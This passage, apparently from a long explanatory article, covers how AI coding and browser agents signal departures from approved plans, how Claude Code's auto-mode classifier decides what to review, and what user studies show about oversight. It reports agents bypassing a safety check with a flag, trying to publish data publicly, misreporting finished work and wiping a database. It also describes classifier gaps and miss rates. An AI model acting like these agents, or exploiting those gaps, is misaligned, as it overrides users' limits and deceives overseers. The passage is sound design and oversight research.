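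The editor could do better without any change to the protocol. It has to replace the plan it displays, but it can keep a copy of the approved version for comparison. Let *A* be the set of steps in the approved list and *L* the set in the latest list, ignoring their statuses. The editor then needs two subtractions:

removed = *A* − *L*

added = *L* − *A*

Here the first gives "Install library A", and the second gives "Write rate limiter" and "Edit the shared configuration file". The editor could display the result like this, with a minus sign for a removed step and a plus sign for an added one:

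```
  Write login tests
- Install library A
+ Write rate limiter
+ Edit the shared configuration file
  Add a rate limit to the login file
  Run the tests
  Update the documentation
```

This is close to the comparison Plover shows before the user approves a revision, except that the agent is already working on the new plan. The developer can see both the missing library and the unexpected configuration change in a few seconds.

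The editor compares the latest list with the approved one, so the minus sign stays until the work ends. If it compared each list with the one before, the changes would appear only briefly. The agent's next update would mark "Write rate limiter" as completed and move on to the configuration file. The steps themselves would be the same as in the previous update, so the diff would be empty and library A would no longer appear.

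Set subtraction can't detect a change of order, because two sets with the same members are equal, so the editor would also have to compare the positions of the steps. It also treats a reworded step as one removal and one addition. If the agent changed "Run the tests" to "Run the test suite", the developer would see two changes even though the step was essentially the same, and after a few of these they would learn to ignore the display.

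If each step in a plan had its own identifier, an editor could match a reworded step to the original, though it still couldn't detect whether the meaning had changed. The Agent Client Protocol doesn't list an identifier among the fields of a plan entry, but a sample call in OpenAI's GPT-5.1 guide includes one. Claude Code's older tool, TodoWrite, sent the whole list each time, while Anthropic's newer Task tools create and update single items by ID.

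A harder problem is that the first list may not match what the user approved. Builder Methods' *Tasks Lists in Claude Code*, a tutorial from before the tools became optional on newer models, describes Claude Code breaking an approved plan into a task list when building starts. The model does this conversion and could leave something out. If it omits a final security check that the approved text calls for, an editor that uses the first list as its baseline will never show the check as missing. To catch the omission, the editor would have to compare the list with the approved text, which is a much less mechanical job.

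### A changed method and an empty diff

The diff worked in the login case because the approved plan mentioned library A in a step of its own. Suppose the agent had proposed a shorter plan:

1. Write login tests
2. Add a rate limit to the login page
3. Run the tests
4. Update the documentation

The developer may have discussed library A with the agent and assumed that step 2 meant installing it. When the installation fails, the agent writes its own rate limiter and edits the shared configuration. It has no need to revise the list, because step 2 still describes the work. The approved list and the final list contain the same four steps:

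removed = none

added = none

So the editor shows no change, and every item eventually gets a tick. The list is accurate, but the developer still doesn't know about the new security code.

More detailed steps would make this less likely, but OpenAI's advice on detail is mixed. Its GPT-5.1 guide recommends two to five items that describe milestones or outcomes and warns against very small steps. "Add a rate limit to the login page" fits that advice. But in Tech Dev Notes' copy of the Codex prompt for the same model, one example of a good plan includes the step "Parse Markdown via CommonMark library", while the corresponding bad plan has only "Add Markdown parser". If the agent later abandoned CommonMark, the change would show only in the first plan.

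More detailed plans also lead to more trivial departures. A reasonable compromise would be to name the method where the user is likely to care about it, such as the choice of library for security code, and keep routine steps general.

A sentence of explanation can also cover changes that the list of steps doesn't show. In OpenAI's example of a changed plan, the agent makes a small edit instead of the helper it promised, which might leave every step name the same. An agent that followed the instruction would write something like "Library A doesn't work with this project, so I'm writing the rate limiter myself." That is more useful than the diff, but the model has to recognise the change and report it honestly, whereas the editor can compute a diff from the lists alone.

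### Progress displays in other products

Companies outside the large AI labs have built similar lists. Cloudera, a data software company, has a tool in which several agents carry out a workflow. Its *Agent task management* describes a "To-Dos" card in each agent's panel, with a counter of completed tasks. The agents write their lists while running, based on the request, and skip them for simple requests.

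A counter is useful for checking whether an agent is still making progress, but it can be misleading when the plan changes. If an agent has finished two of five tasks and drops one of the others, progress rises from 40% to 50% although the agent has done no work. In the login case, the list grows from five steps to six, so progress would fall from 20% to about 17%. A developer might wonder why, but couldn't tell from the number alone that the change involved library A.

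Warp, a terminal program with a built-in coding agent, handles dropped tasks more carefully. Its task list marks cancelled tasks with a separate symbol, and the company says the agent's final summary explains why it skipped any tasks or couldn't complete them. "Install library A" could therefore stay on the list, marked as cancelled, with the reason given in the summary. This small addition to an ordinary checklist is better than having the agent silently delete dropped steps.

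### When the list and the plan disagree

The code editor Cursor has a plan mode that produces a written plan and a to-do list, both of which the user can refine before pressing a "Build" button. The plan and the list can be inconsistent, and users have reported several versions of this problem on Cursor's forum.

In *Plan mode - ToDo list does not update*, a user and the agent agreed on some changes, and the agent updated the written plan but not the to-do list. A later report, *In plan mode, models cannot seem to update todo list properly*, concerned a version from November 2025. That user found that the model could add steps to the list but not remove them, despite repeated requests, and that it put new steps at the end even when they belonged in the middle.

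The user couldn't tell whether the model had failed to change the list or Cursor had failed to display the change. Either way, they could no longer tell what the agent would build if they pressed the button. A member of Cursor's staff confirmed a bug in plan mode and suggested editing the plan file by hand or starting a new plan.

Some users had no list at all. In *Plan Mode: No Todo generated*, people using versions from January 2026 got detailed plans with empty to-do lists, and the agent asked them how to proceed. The next month, *Plan Mode is missing To Do list, affects Auto and multiple models* reported that the list hadn't worked for one user since December. It was missing with one of OpenAI's Codex models, Cursor's own Composer 1.5 and the setting that picks a model automatically, but it appeared with Claude Opus 4.6. Staff called this a known issue and said that non-Anthropic models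 were more likely to get the task format wrong.

These failures happened before the agent started building, when the user could still refuse to continue. Faults during the work are more serious for a design that relies on the list to show users when the agent has departed from the plan. In *Cursor does not use a to-do list*, a staff member acknowledged that, while the agent was running, lists could fail to update, mark completed tasks incorrectly or show empty text.

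The forum complaints show a weakness of passive notices. When a task list stops updating, the agent carries on and the screen looks much as it would if everything were going to plan, whereas a broken blocking notice will often leave the agent stuck, so the user finds out. The complaints can't show how common these faults were, because people whose lists work rarely write in, and Cursor may have fixed many of the faults since.

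### Keeping a record of decisions

OpenAI has also promoted execution plans for long coding tasks. These are longer documents that the agent revises as it works, and they include a record of its decisions. That record can preserve the reason for a change even after the agent has updated its task list, which shows only what it intends to do now.

For the login page, an entry might read: "Wrote our own rate limiter because library A is incompatible with this project. This also requires a change to the shared configuration file." The entry would be just as useful under the shorter plan, where the diff was empty, and it would help a colleague who wondered months later why the team was maintaining its own security code.

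The drawback is that the user has to open the document. A checklist can sit in a corner of the screen, but few people will keep rereading several pages to see whether the agent has added a paragraph. The Agent Client Protocol now lets an agent send a whole document as its plan, with an optional path to the file where the agent keeps it. Zed supports the path, but as of November 2026 neither the Claude adapter nor the Codex adapter was sending a path, according to anna239. Each update replaces the whole document, so even a user who had it on screen would depend on the editor to point out the new entry.

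## The case for interrupting only for risky actions and reviewing the result

Re-approval and live task lists both need the user's attention while the agent is working. A developer can manage that with one agent, but Vorwerck (2026) argues in *Running auto mode in production* that a person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. The alternative is to interrupt only when the agent is about to do something dangerous, and otherwise let the user review the finished work.

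Part of the argument is that most departures don't matter to the user. In the hotel search, very few people would object to the agent visiting the hotel's own website. The user wanted the cancellation terms, and the plan's list of sites was only the agent's guess about where to find them.

The argument also depends on how good the models are. Stopping to ask is worthwhile only if the user's answer is likely to be better than the agent's own choice, which happens less often as models improve. In *N things I believe about coding with LLMs*, Jeff (2026) describes giving up plan mode for roughly this reason. Jeff thinks models still plan but no longer need to ask permission first.

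Departures from the plan are also a poor guide to risk. An approved plan can include a database migration that destroys customer records if it goes wrong, while an unplanned visit to a hotel's website does no harm. A product that stopped only for departures would interrupt the user about the website but run the migration without asking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Users might answer more carefully if they saw a few prompts about risky actions instead of a stream of trivial ones.

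### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option on 24 March 2026. It made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Version 2.1.283, which *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described on 28 September, extended the default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider. Many developers therefore use this design without having chosen it.

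The action classifier reviews only some of what the agent does. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code takes each action through these steps, with a few exceptions, and stops at the first that applies:

1. If the action matches a rule the user has set, Claude Code allows it, blocks it or asks the user, as the rule requires.
2. If the action only reads something, or edits a file in the project's working directory, Claude Code allows it.
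3. Claude Code sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.

Step 2 lets an agent rewrite any source file in the project without review, except for protected files such as the agent's own settings. Anthropic's reasons are that checking routine edits would slow the work down and that developers can inspect them later through version control.

For the actions it reviews, the classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls apart from read-only lookups, and the project's CLAUDE.md file, which holds standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they could lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the results of tool calls, because they might contain hostile instructions from a web page.

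Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user would have allowed. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions the user had clearly requested. Anthropic therefore included the user's messages as a record of what the user wanted.

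### The request, the danger and the plan

The classifier's decision depends on both how dangerous an action is and what the user requested. Anthropic divides its blocking rules into hard and soft ones. A hard rule, such as the built-in one against sending private data outside, applies whatever the user wants. A soft rule, such as the one against force-pushing (overwriting the history of shared code), can be overridden by an exception in the settings or an explicit request. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force push, but "clean up the repo" is not explicit enough.

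Anthropic's account of this process describes no step that compares an action with an approved plan. The classifier may not have the plan in a form that shows the user accepted it. Ronacher (2025) found that the tool for leaving plan mode read the plan from a file rather than taking its text as input. Anthropic's change log entry for 9 November 2026 refers to the plan in that tool's result, but Claude Code removes tool results from the requests it sends to the classifier.

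The classifier might still receive the plan's text from the tool call that wrote the file, but the text would then look like the agent's own writing. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now run the check as part of ordinary model requests and may have more information. But Anthropic describes the user's request as the standard for the check.

The classifier might also block a step that the user had approved. Suppose an approved plan includes a force push. The user agreed to it only by picking an option from a menu, but Anthropic requires the user's own message to name the action and the branch.

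### The login page in auto mode

Installing library A takes a shell command, which would normally go to the classifier. If the classifier allows it but the installation fails, the agent writes its own rate limiter and edits the shared configuration file. Both are edits to ordinary project files, so Claude Code allows them without using the classifier. The agent then runs the tests with a harmless shell command, updates the documentation and finishes.

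The developer has had no prompt or notification, because the whole departure took place in edits that nobody reviewed. If the agent had tried to install library B instead, the classifier would normally have checked that command. The established library would have been checked more closely than the home-made security code, which seems backwards, although it makes sense if the concern is running unfamiliar code from the internet.

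The agent could still mention the problem, but Anthropic says auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or a skill (a saved set of instructions) explicitly relies on them. The developer is therefore less likely to hear about library A before the agent finishes.

A developer might add "Don't change shared configuration without asking me" to the request. The classifier treats such boundaries as a reason to block. However, an ordinary edit to the configuration file never reaches the classifier, so the boundary would depend on the agent following it. A rule in the settings that makes Claude Code ask before editing that file would be more reliable, because Claude Code applies such rules first.

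For dangerous departures, auto mode works much better. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the user could decide what to do next. In another of Anthropic's examples, a deployment command failed a safety check and the agent ran it again with a flag that skipped the check.

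These cases began much as the login case did, with a planned method failing and the agent finding another way to reach the goal. They differed in the harm they could cause, which auto mode is designed to detect. It isn't designed to tell developers that their security code differs from what they expected.

### What happens after a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the work usually continues. Claude Code gives the agent a reason, typically the name of the rule, and the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. The user gets a notification and can approve another attempt from a list of recent denials. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to permission prompts. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the prompted action.

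Denying an action can therefore cause a departure from the approved plan. If the plan called for that action, the agent has to do something else, but the notification is about the action it didn't take. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto since mid-May 2026 included at least one denial.

During an unattended run, no one is there to answer a prompt. In March, Anthropic's rule was to end such a run when it reached the limit on blocked actions. Now the agent skips a blocked action and keeps working. This avoids losing a night's work over one blocked command, but the agent may finish without completing a planned step.

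### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic published its first error rates on 25 March 2026. The classifier worked in two stages. A fast filter gave a yes-or-no decision on each action and leaned towards blocking, and a second stage reasoned more carefully about anything the filter had flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error counted | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
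|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed most of the needless blocks, so only about one in 250 harmless calls was still blocked, but it let more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could easily be 10% or 25%. It also dates from when the default classifier was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5.

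The reason for the misses may matter more than their rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "Clean up the PR" as consent to a force push. If a classifier often misjudges consent to an obviously dangerous action, it would probably also misjudge whether "Add a rate limit" covers home-made code.

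In August, Anthropic compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers in a coding study, replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Testers refused only six of the commands that the classifier missed.

This is strong evidence that a classifier can spot dangerous commands better than routine human approval does. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been more careless than usual, but the gap is very large. The study didn't test whether anyone would notice a safe action that departed from a plan.

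Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own modes and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

*Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, on besthub.dev, summarises a stress test with a much less favourable result. The researchers wrote 128 scenarios that varied in ways such as the level of risk and how much an action could affect. Auto mode failed to stop 115 of 142 actions (81%) that went beyond what the user had authorised. Among actions of the type that goes to the classifier, it missed about 70%.

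These scenarios were built to be difficult, so 81% isn't an estimate of how auto mode performs in ordinary use. The difference between the two rates suggests that some misses came from actions the classifier never reviewed, as in the login case.

Anthropic also reports that users rejected only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presented. The higher rate doesn't prove that users read plans carefully, but it suggests that they take plans more seriously than permission prompts. If so, the approved plan may be the best record of what the user wanted, which counts against having the classifier work without it.

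### Claude in Chrome's approval modes

Anthropic's browser agent moved in the same direction during 2026. Anthropic renamed its two existing modes and added an automatic one between them:

| Mode | Earlier name | Approved plan | Check on later actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manually approve | Ask before acting | Yes | The user decides on anything outside the plan and on sensitive actions |
| Automatically approve | None | No | A classifier reviews actions and blocks unsafe ones |
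| Skip all approvals | Act without asking | No | No automatic check |

A mode tied to an approved plan still exists under the name "Manually approve". Anthropic describes it a little confusingly, saying both that Claude asks before each action and that Claude can act independently within the plan once the user has approved it.

In automatic mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions against the user's original request. Anthropic gives opening a new website and entering text into a page as examples of actions it checks. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or stops to ask the user. If the classifier keeps blocking it, the agent goes back to asking about each step.

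This works well at first for the hotel search. The hotel's own website clearly fits a request for its cancellation terms, so the agent should be able to open it without interrupting the user. But reading the terms for a different week is also safe and resembles the request, so the classifier is unlikely to block it. The user could then rely on the wrong terms unless the agent's answer gives the dates.

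### Nadeem's case against plan mode

The argument so far assumes that an agent can safely depart from a plan. *Plan mode is dead* (Nadeem, 2026) goes further and questions whether products should be built around an approved plan at all. Nadeem founded Nuanced, a desktop coding app in which the user and the agent wrote a detailed specification together before the agent started building. The app failed to win people over, and she published an explanation on 24 September 2026.

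In her account, plan modes gave the agent precise enough instructions and helped people understand what they were building. She thinks better models are quickly making the first purpose obsolete, because an agent can now explore a large project and make reasonable assumptions by itself. The product doesn't need to ask the user about decisions that the model can reliably make alone.

She thinks the second purpose matters more than ever, but that a plan document serves it badly. Nuanced's specifications were long and written by AI, and she herself struggled to pay attention while reading them. Her team built a guided tour of the important parts, which added still more text to the screen. She wondered why the full document existed if people needed a shorter version to use it.

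She also objects to the order of the work. Nuanced had people settle their questions, approve the specification and then wait for the code. But people often try something, learn from the result and change their minds. If they have to approve a plan first, they must finish thinking before they have seen anything work, which also plausibly explains why agents depart from plans so often.

Jiqizhixin, a Chinese technology outlet, translated the whole post, including its discussion of unsolved problems. Nadeem expects agents' work to become harder to understand as people go from running five agents to running hundreds, because nobody can read every conversation or ask for an explanation of every change. She thinks agents need to find the few places where human attention would help most and provide enough context for it to be useful.

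This is a good description of what the login developer needs. The choice between a library and home-made security code is the sort of decision an agent should pick out, but auto mode picks out dangerous actions instead. Nadeem's argument supports dropping long plans much more than it supports saying nothing when a method changes.

The point about reliable decisions is also incomplete. A model could write an excellent rate limiter and still make the wrong choice for a team that doesn't want to maintain one. Better models will make fewer technical mistakes, but they can't always work out a preference that nobody has told them. Nadeem's evidence also comes mainly from one product, whose specifications may have been unusually tiresome.

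Developers who replied to the post disagreed about this. One, who said they worked on Claude Code, reported using plan mode less and less because models understood the purpose of a task better and planning for complex work had become a back-and-forth process. Another defended plan mode for large projects because it lets developers check the design before the agent builds it. That developer feared that without this step, code review would become a formality and people would stop understanding their own code.

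### Reviewing the finished work

If the agent doesn't ask during the work, much depends on the review at the end. For code, this is usually a review of a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into the shared project. Anthropic describes two companies that work this way with auto mode. A team at Adobe has agents build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and its engineers receive finished pull requests. Nuro runs research agents overnight to improve scores on its evaluations, and they return pull requests by morning.

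Anthropic doesn't describe either company comparing the result with an approved plan. Nuro's agents may not need a detailed plan, since their goal is a better score and how they reach it is less important. For the login page, the method does matter, because the developer has approved a particular one.

The main thing a reviewer sees is a code diff, which shows how the files have changed. For the login page, the list of files might look like this:

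```
new      login tests
new      rate limiter
changed  login file
changed  shared configuration file
changed  documentation
```

A developer who reads the code diff carefully will find the home-made code and the configuration change, even under the shorter plan described earlier, where the live task list showed no difference. But the diff compares the new code with the old code, and library A was in neither, so a colleague who hadn't seen the plan couldn't tell that the developer had expected a library.

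The agent's final report can fill this gap with one sentence about library A, if the agent includes it. The session transcript that Claude Code keeps is more complete, and Anthropic's default rules make it harder for the agent to tamper with by blocking the agent from writing to transcript files. The transcript would include the failed installation, but the developer would have to search for it among everything else the agent did.

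The Claude Code developer who replied to Nadeem had a more useful habit. For complicated changes to core systems, they sometimes have Claude write an explanation, draw a diagram or build an interactive demo, and attach it to the pull request. Jiqizhixin reports that this material covers the alternatives as well as the change. Such an explanation would naturally mention library A, and the reviewer would see it when deciding whether to accept the code.

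Final review also has to happen before the changes take effect. Auto mode's default rules block the agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no human has approved. However, they now allow it to push code straight to the project's main branch, which Anthropic's original rules blocked. Unless the project has its own branch protection, the login agent could add its code without a pull request.

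A team can set a rule that makes Claude Code ask before it runs any command that begins with "git push". Anthropic warns that the agent could still push with a slightly different command and avoid the prompt. For teams that need a firmer check, Anthropic recommends a script that inspects the full command.

Claude Code does have one automatic review of finished work. When the main agent hands part of a task to a subagent, the classifier checks the subagent's actions and final report before the main agent reads the report. If the classifier finds a problem, it adds a security warning to the report. This is again a check for danger, and the warning goes to the main agent rather than to the user.

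Nuanced came closer to comparing the result with the plan. Nadeem designed it to carry the user's requirements from the approved specification through review and verification, and to make sure the code followed them. Auto mode could do this too, without the long documents. Even showing the five approved steps beside the code diff would let a reviewer see that library A was missing.

Claude Code already has most of what this needs because it stores its plans as files, but it would also have to save a separate copy when the user approves a plan. Otherwise the agent may be able to edit the plan after approval, because Anthropic exempts the current session's plan files from the special protection it gives to most of Claude's own folder.

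## Do users notice a change that does not stop the work?

A passive notice, unlike a blocking one, can't guarantee that the user finds out about a change. The login developer learns of a change from a revised task list only if they look at the list while it shows the change, see what is different and realise that the difference matters. If each of these happened 70% of the time, independently of the others, the developer would learn of only about a third of changes.

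The case for letting the agent carry on depends heavily on whether users notice the change. A developer who never notices that library A is gone hasn't chosen to ignore the change, so their silence doesn't mean they agree.

### Complaints about agents that change course

The largest body of evidence on unannounced departures is a collection of Reddit complaints that Mittal and colleagues published in October 2026. They gathered 163,487 posts, written between January 2025 and June 2026, from eight communities that discuss AI agents and language models. They looked for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect, and didn't count cases where an agent couldn't solve a coding problem.

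The researchers drafted their categories from 120 posts and then had a language model label the whole collection. The model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. These were the five most common types:

| What the agent did | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
| Broke an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected course | 763 | 11.5% |
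| Gave a false account of what it had done | 679 | 10.3% |
| Used far more time or money than the task needed | 603 | 9.1% |

Two of the researchers checked a sample of 95 posts by hand. The model's labels were nearly always right (average precision 0.95), but the model missed about a third of the failures they found, so the true totals are probably higher.

The 763 departures include some from plans the user had accepted and some from procedures the user had taken for granted, such as testing a fix before applying it. The paper doesn't give separate counts for the two.

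The false accounts also make passive notices less reliable, because a task list or final report is usually the agent's own account of its work. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so. If the login agent marked "Install library A" as completed, even a developer who checked the list carefully would wrongly believe that the agent had installed it.

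For a later survey, Mittal and colleagues had a model turn real complaints into short scenarios. One scenario describes a departure from a plan. A developer wants to stop an app from creating two types of notification, and the agent's plan includes a helper that the developer can choose to run later to delete old notifications. Instead, the agent runs a command that wipes the live database. The developer finds out by refreshing the admin console and seeing that everything is gone.

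Mittal and colleagues classify departures from a plan as adherence failures, along with broken instructions, poor plans and failures to adapt. Their share of reports fell from 31.43% to 20.65% between January 2025 and June 2026. The researchers suggest that models have become better at following instructions, which seems likely. However, complaints about agents that wasted resources or didn't know when to stop took up a growing share over the same period, which would reduce the share of adherence failures even if they were just as common as before. The paper also doesn't include a separate trend for plan departures.

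### Why 11.5% is not a rate of occurrence

The 11.5% figure is a share of complaints. Nobody knows how many plans these users' agents carried out without trouble, so the figure can't show how often agents depart from a plan. It also doesn't reliably show which failures are most common.

Mittal and colleagues tested this by surveying 73 experienced agent users in July and August 2026. Each person read about five of the 23 types of failure and reported which ones they had experienced. The ranking of failures by how many people had experienced them was almost unrelated to the ranking by share of Reddit reports, with a correlation of 0.031, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery and apology had experienced it, but it made up only 1.3% of the Reddit reports.

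People's memories didn't help much either. Before reading any scenarios, the participants tried to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind being studied.

Users can't complain about a departure they never notice. A developer who doesn't learn about library A, for example, has nothing to post. In the survey, people were more likely to report having experienced the types of failure that were easier to notice, with a correlation of 0.46. Familiarity might make common failures easier to notice, but people also can't report failures they missed. Reddit complaints therefore probably over-represent departures that eventually became obvious.

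Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it was to notice. Across the 23 types, these ratings had a correlation of −0.61, so failures rated more serious were generally rated harder to notice. The serious, hard-to-notice failures included bypassing security controls and taking consequential actions without asking.

This is worrying, but it rests on people's ratings rather than a measurement of what they notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure, and some were imagining a failure they had never experienced. Raters may also have judged some failures serious partly because they would be hard to spot. The paper charts the ratings for plan departures without printing the values, and its text doesn't name plan departures among the serious failures that are hardest to notice.

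### Whether anyone is watching

A live task list is most useful to someone who looks at it while the agent works. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they supervise agents. The developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. Felder and colleagues, who discuss these interviews, say the developers rarely watched the agent work.

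Some of them also spent less effort reviewing the code because they assumed the agent would follow the plan. A login developer with both habits would miss the change in the task list and have little reason to look for it afterwards.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) heard similar accounts from 12 regular AI users. One scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked in the background. Another gave the agent a prompt, did something else and came back to inspect the result. A third didn't look at much of what the agent was doing unless something wasn't working. This is fairly sensible, since people delegate tasks largely so that they can do something else.

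People can miss things when they look away from a browsing agent, as a 12-person trial of Magentic-UI shows. Eight of the participants wanted to leave the agent running while they did other work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which appears to be the same one that Mozannar and colleagues reported earlier.

In the task about aquarium passes, the agent assumed that the family buying them didn't live in Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Like a departure from a written plan, the assumption was a choice the agent made during the work, and a user who wasn't prompted could see it only by watching at the right time.

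A changing display is even less useful to someone who can't see it. In *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025), four blind and low-vision people used a browser agent for their own tasks for a week. The agent kept a numbered history of its reasoning and actions, but participants had trouble following what it was doing. In 13% of the requests it could carry out, several options fitted equally well and the agent picked one without offering a choice. When one participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, the agent chose one of several flavours that cost the same without mentioning the others.

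Someone using a screen reader (software that reads the page aloud) could easily miss a minus sign beside a deleted step. Morae, the agent Peng and colleagues built, gives audio feedback as it takes each action. A short spoken message that library A had failed could also reach a sighted developer who was looking at another window. But the developer would soon mute an agent that announced every small change.

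### Following a busy log

Some people do watch agents work. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, first released in September 2025, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) observed 31 people who were new to agents. Participants spent up to 20 minutes on each of two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides. They used either Manus, which shows a detailed log beside a live view of its computer, or OpenAI's Operator, which had a simpler chat interface.

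Some participants cared only about the finished result, while others wanted regular updates so they could supervise the work. Both groups found the logs hard to follow because the important milestones were buried in dense, uniform text. One person described "almost an overwhelming amount of information". In a log like that, a line about library A would look much like the lines about opening files.

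Of the 31 participants, 14 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent. Operator generally froze without showing an error message, and many people didn't realise that it had failed. One thought they might have missed the failure because they were unfamiliar with the product. Since there was generally no message, these errors can't show whether people would notice one, but they suggest that people can't easily tell from the screen alone that something has gone wrong.

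Participants in the study also noticed some changes of method. Agents sometimes made slides by writing code, and one participant was surprised that Manus built them in HTML. When Operator did something similar, another participant felt left out of the process and became pessimistic about the result. Both could see that the method wasn't what they had expected, but people who don't know a tool can't easily judge whether the agent was right to use it.

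The participants were beginners, and OpenAI has since merged Operator into a newer product. On the other hand, the researchers periodically asked participants what they thought was happening, which probably made them pay more attention than they would have at home.

### Finding errors in a record of the work

A user who was away can read the agent's log afterwards. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied how well this works among technology company employees who had some experience with agents.

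In the Magentic-UI trial, 10 of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task gave the wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

In another task, a participant asked the agent for a pizza and two side dishes. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. Another person noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website for the aquarium task but decided to trust it anyway. In the hotel search, the equivalent would be seeing that the agent had left the approved booking sites and letting it continue without checking where it had gone.

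The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished run. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The Citation display explained the answer in text, with links to screenshots. The Specification listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first trial, judged whether the agent's answers were correct. When the answer was wrong, they did as follows:

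| Display | Judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 542 seconds |

Each display came with different questions, which may explain some of these differences. For some questions, "insufficient information" also counted as a correct judgement. Participants' explanations may be more useful than the percentages. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

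This is a problem for live task lists. After library A fails, the revised list still looks reasonable, and a developer who glances at it might feel reassured. A list of assumptions would be more likely to help if it included an entry such as "Assumed that you would accept home-made security code".

The researchers' last study tested that approach more carefully. They built an interface that showed requirements, assumptions and links to the relevant parts of the log, and compared it with the ordinary log and screenshots. With each interface, twelve new participants judged four answers, two of which were wrong. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web.

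Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary log and 77% with the new interface. Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each, a count calculated from the averages in the paper. The small improvement came entirely from two correct answers that participants rejected with the ordinary log.

Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer did so faster with the new interface, taking an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, averaging 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64 for the ordinary log. These figures are rough because the sample was small, but a clearer display is hardly an improvement if people are wrong just as often and more confident when they are.

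One possible reason is that the interface repeated the agent's mistakes. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's reasoning, so a requirement still got a green tick if the agent had wrongly judged it to be met. A task list has the same weakness when the agent ticks off the items itself. These participants also knew that their job was to look for errors, whereas the login developer may not be looking for any.

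### When the tests pass

Dissanayake and colleagues ran a larger experiment on finished code, in which 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed a required check and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the check but contained a defect.

The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functionality, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

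This wasn't mainly because people failed to check the code. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required check, though in 23 of those they took only a generic step, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it showed.

In one task, for example, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed this, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero.

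The login developer could easily make the same mistake. They might run the tests, try a few wrong passwords and conclude that everything was fine. Neither check would reveal that library A was missing, because the home-made code also limits login attempts. They would have to look for the library itself, which is easy to do, but they would need to suspect a problem first.

The 39% figure doesn't apply directly to changed plans because the experiment used faulty code. The share of defects fixed also ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

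Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and overall participants did no better on hidden defects after a visible failure than before one. But if the drop is real, a notice in the morning may not make a developer more careful when reviewing the code that afternoon. It would be safer to repeat the message about library A beside the finished code.

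### What people do afterwards

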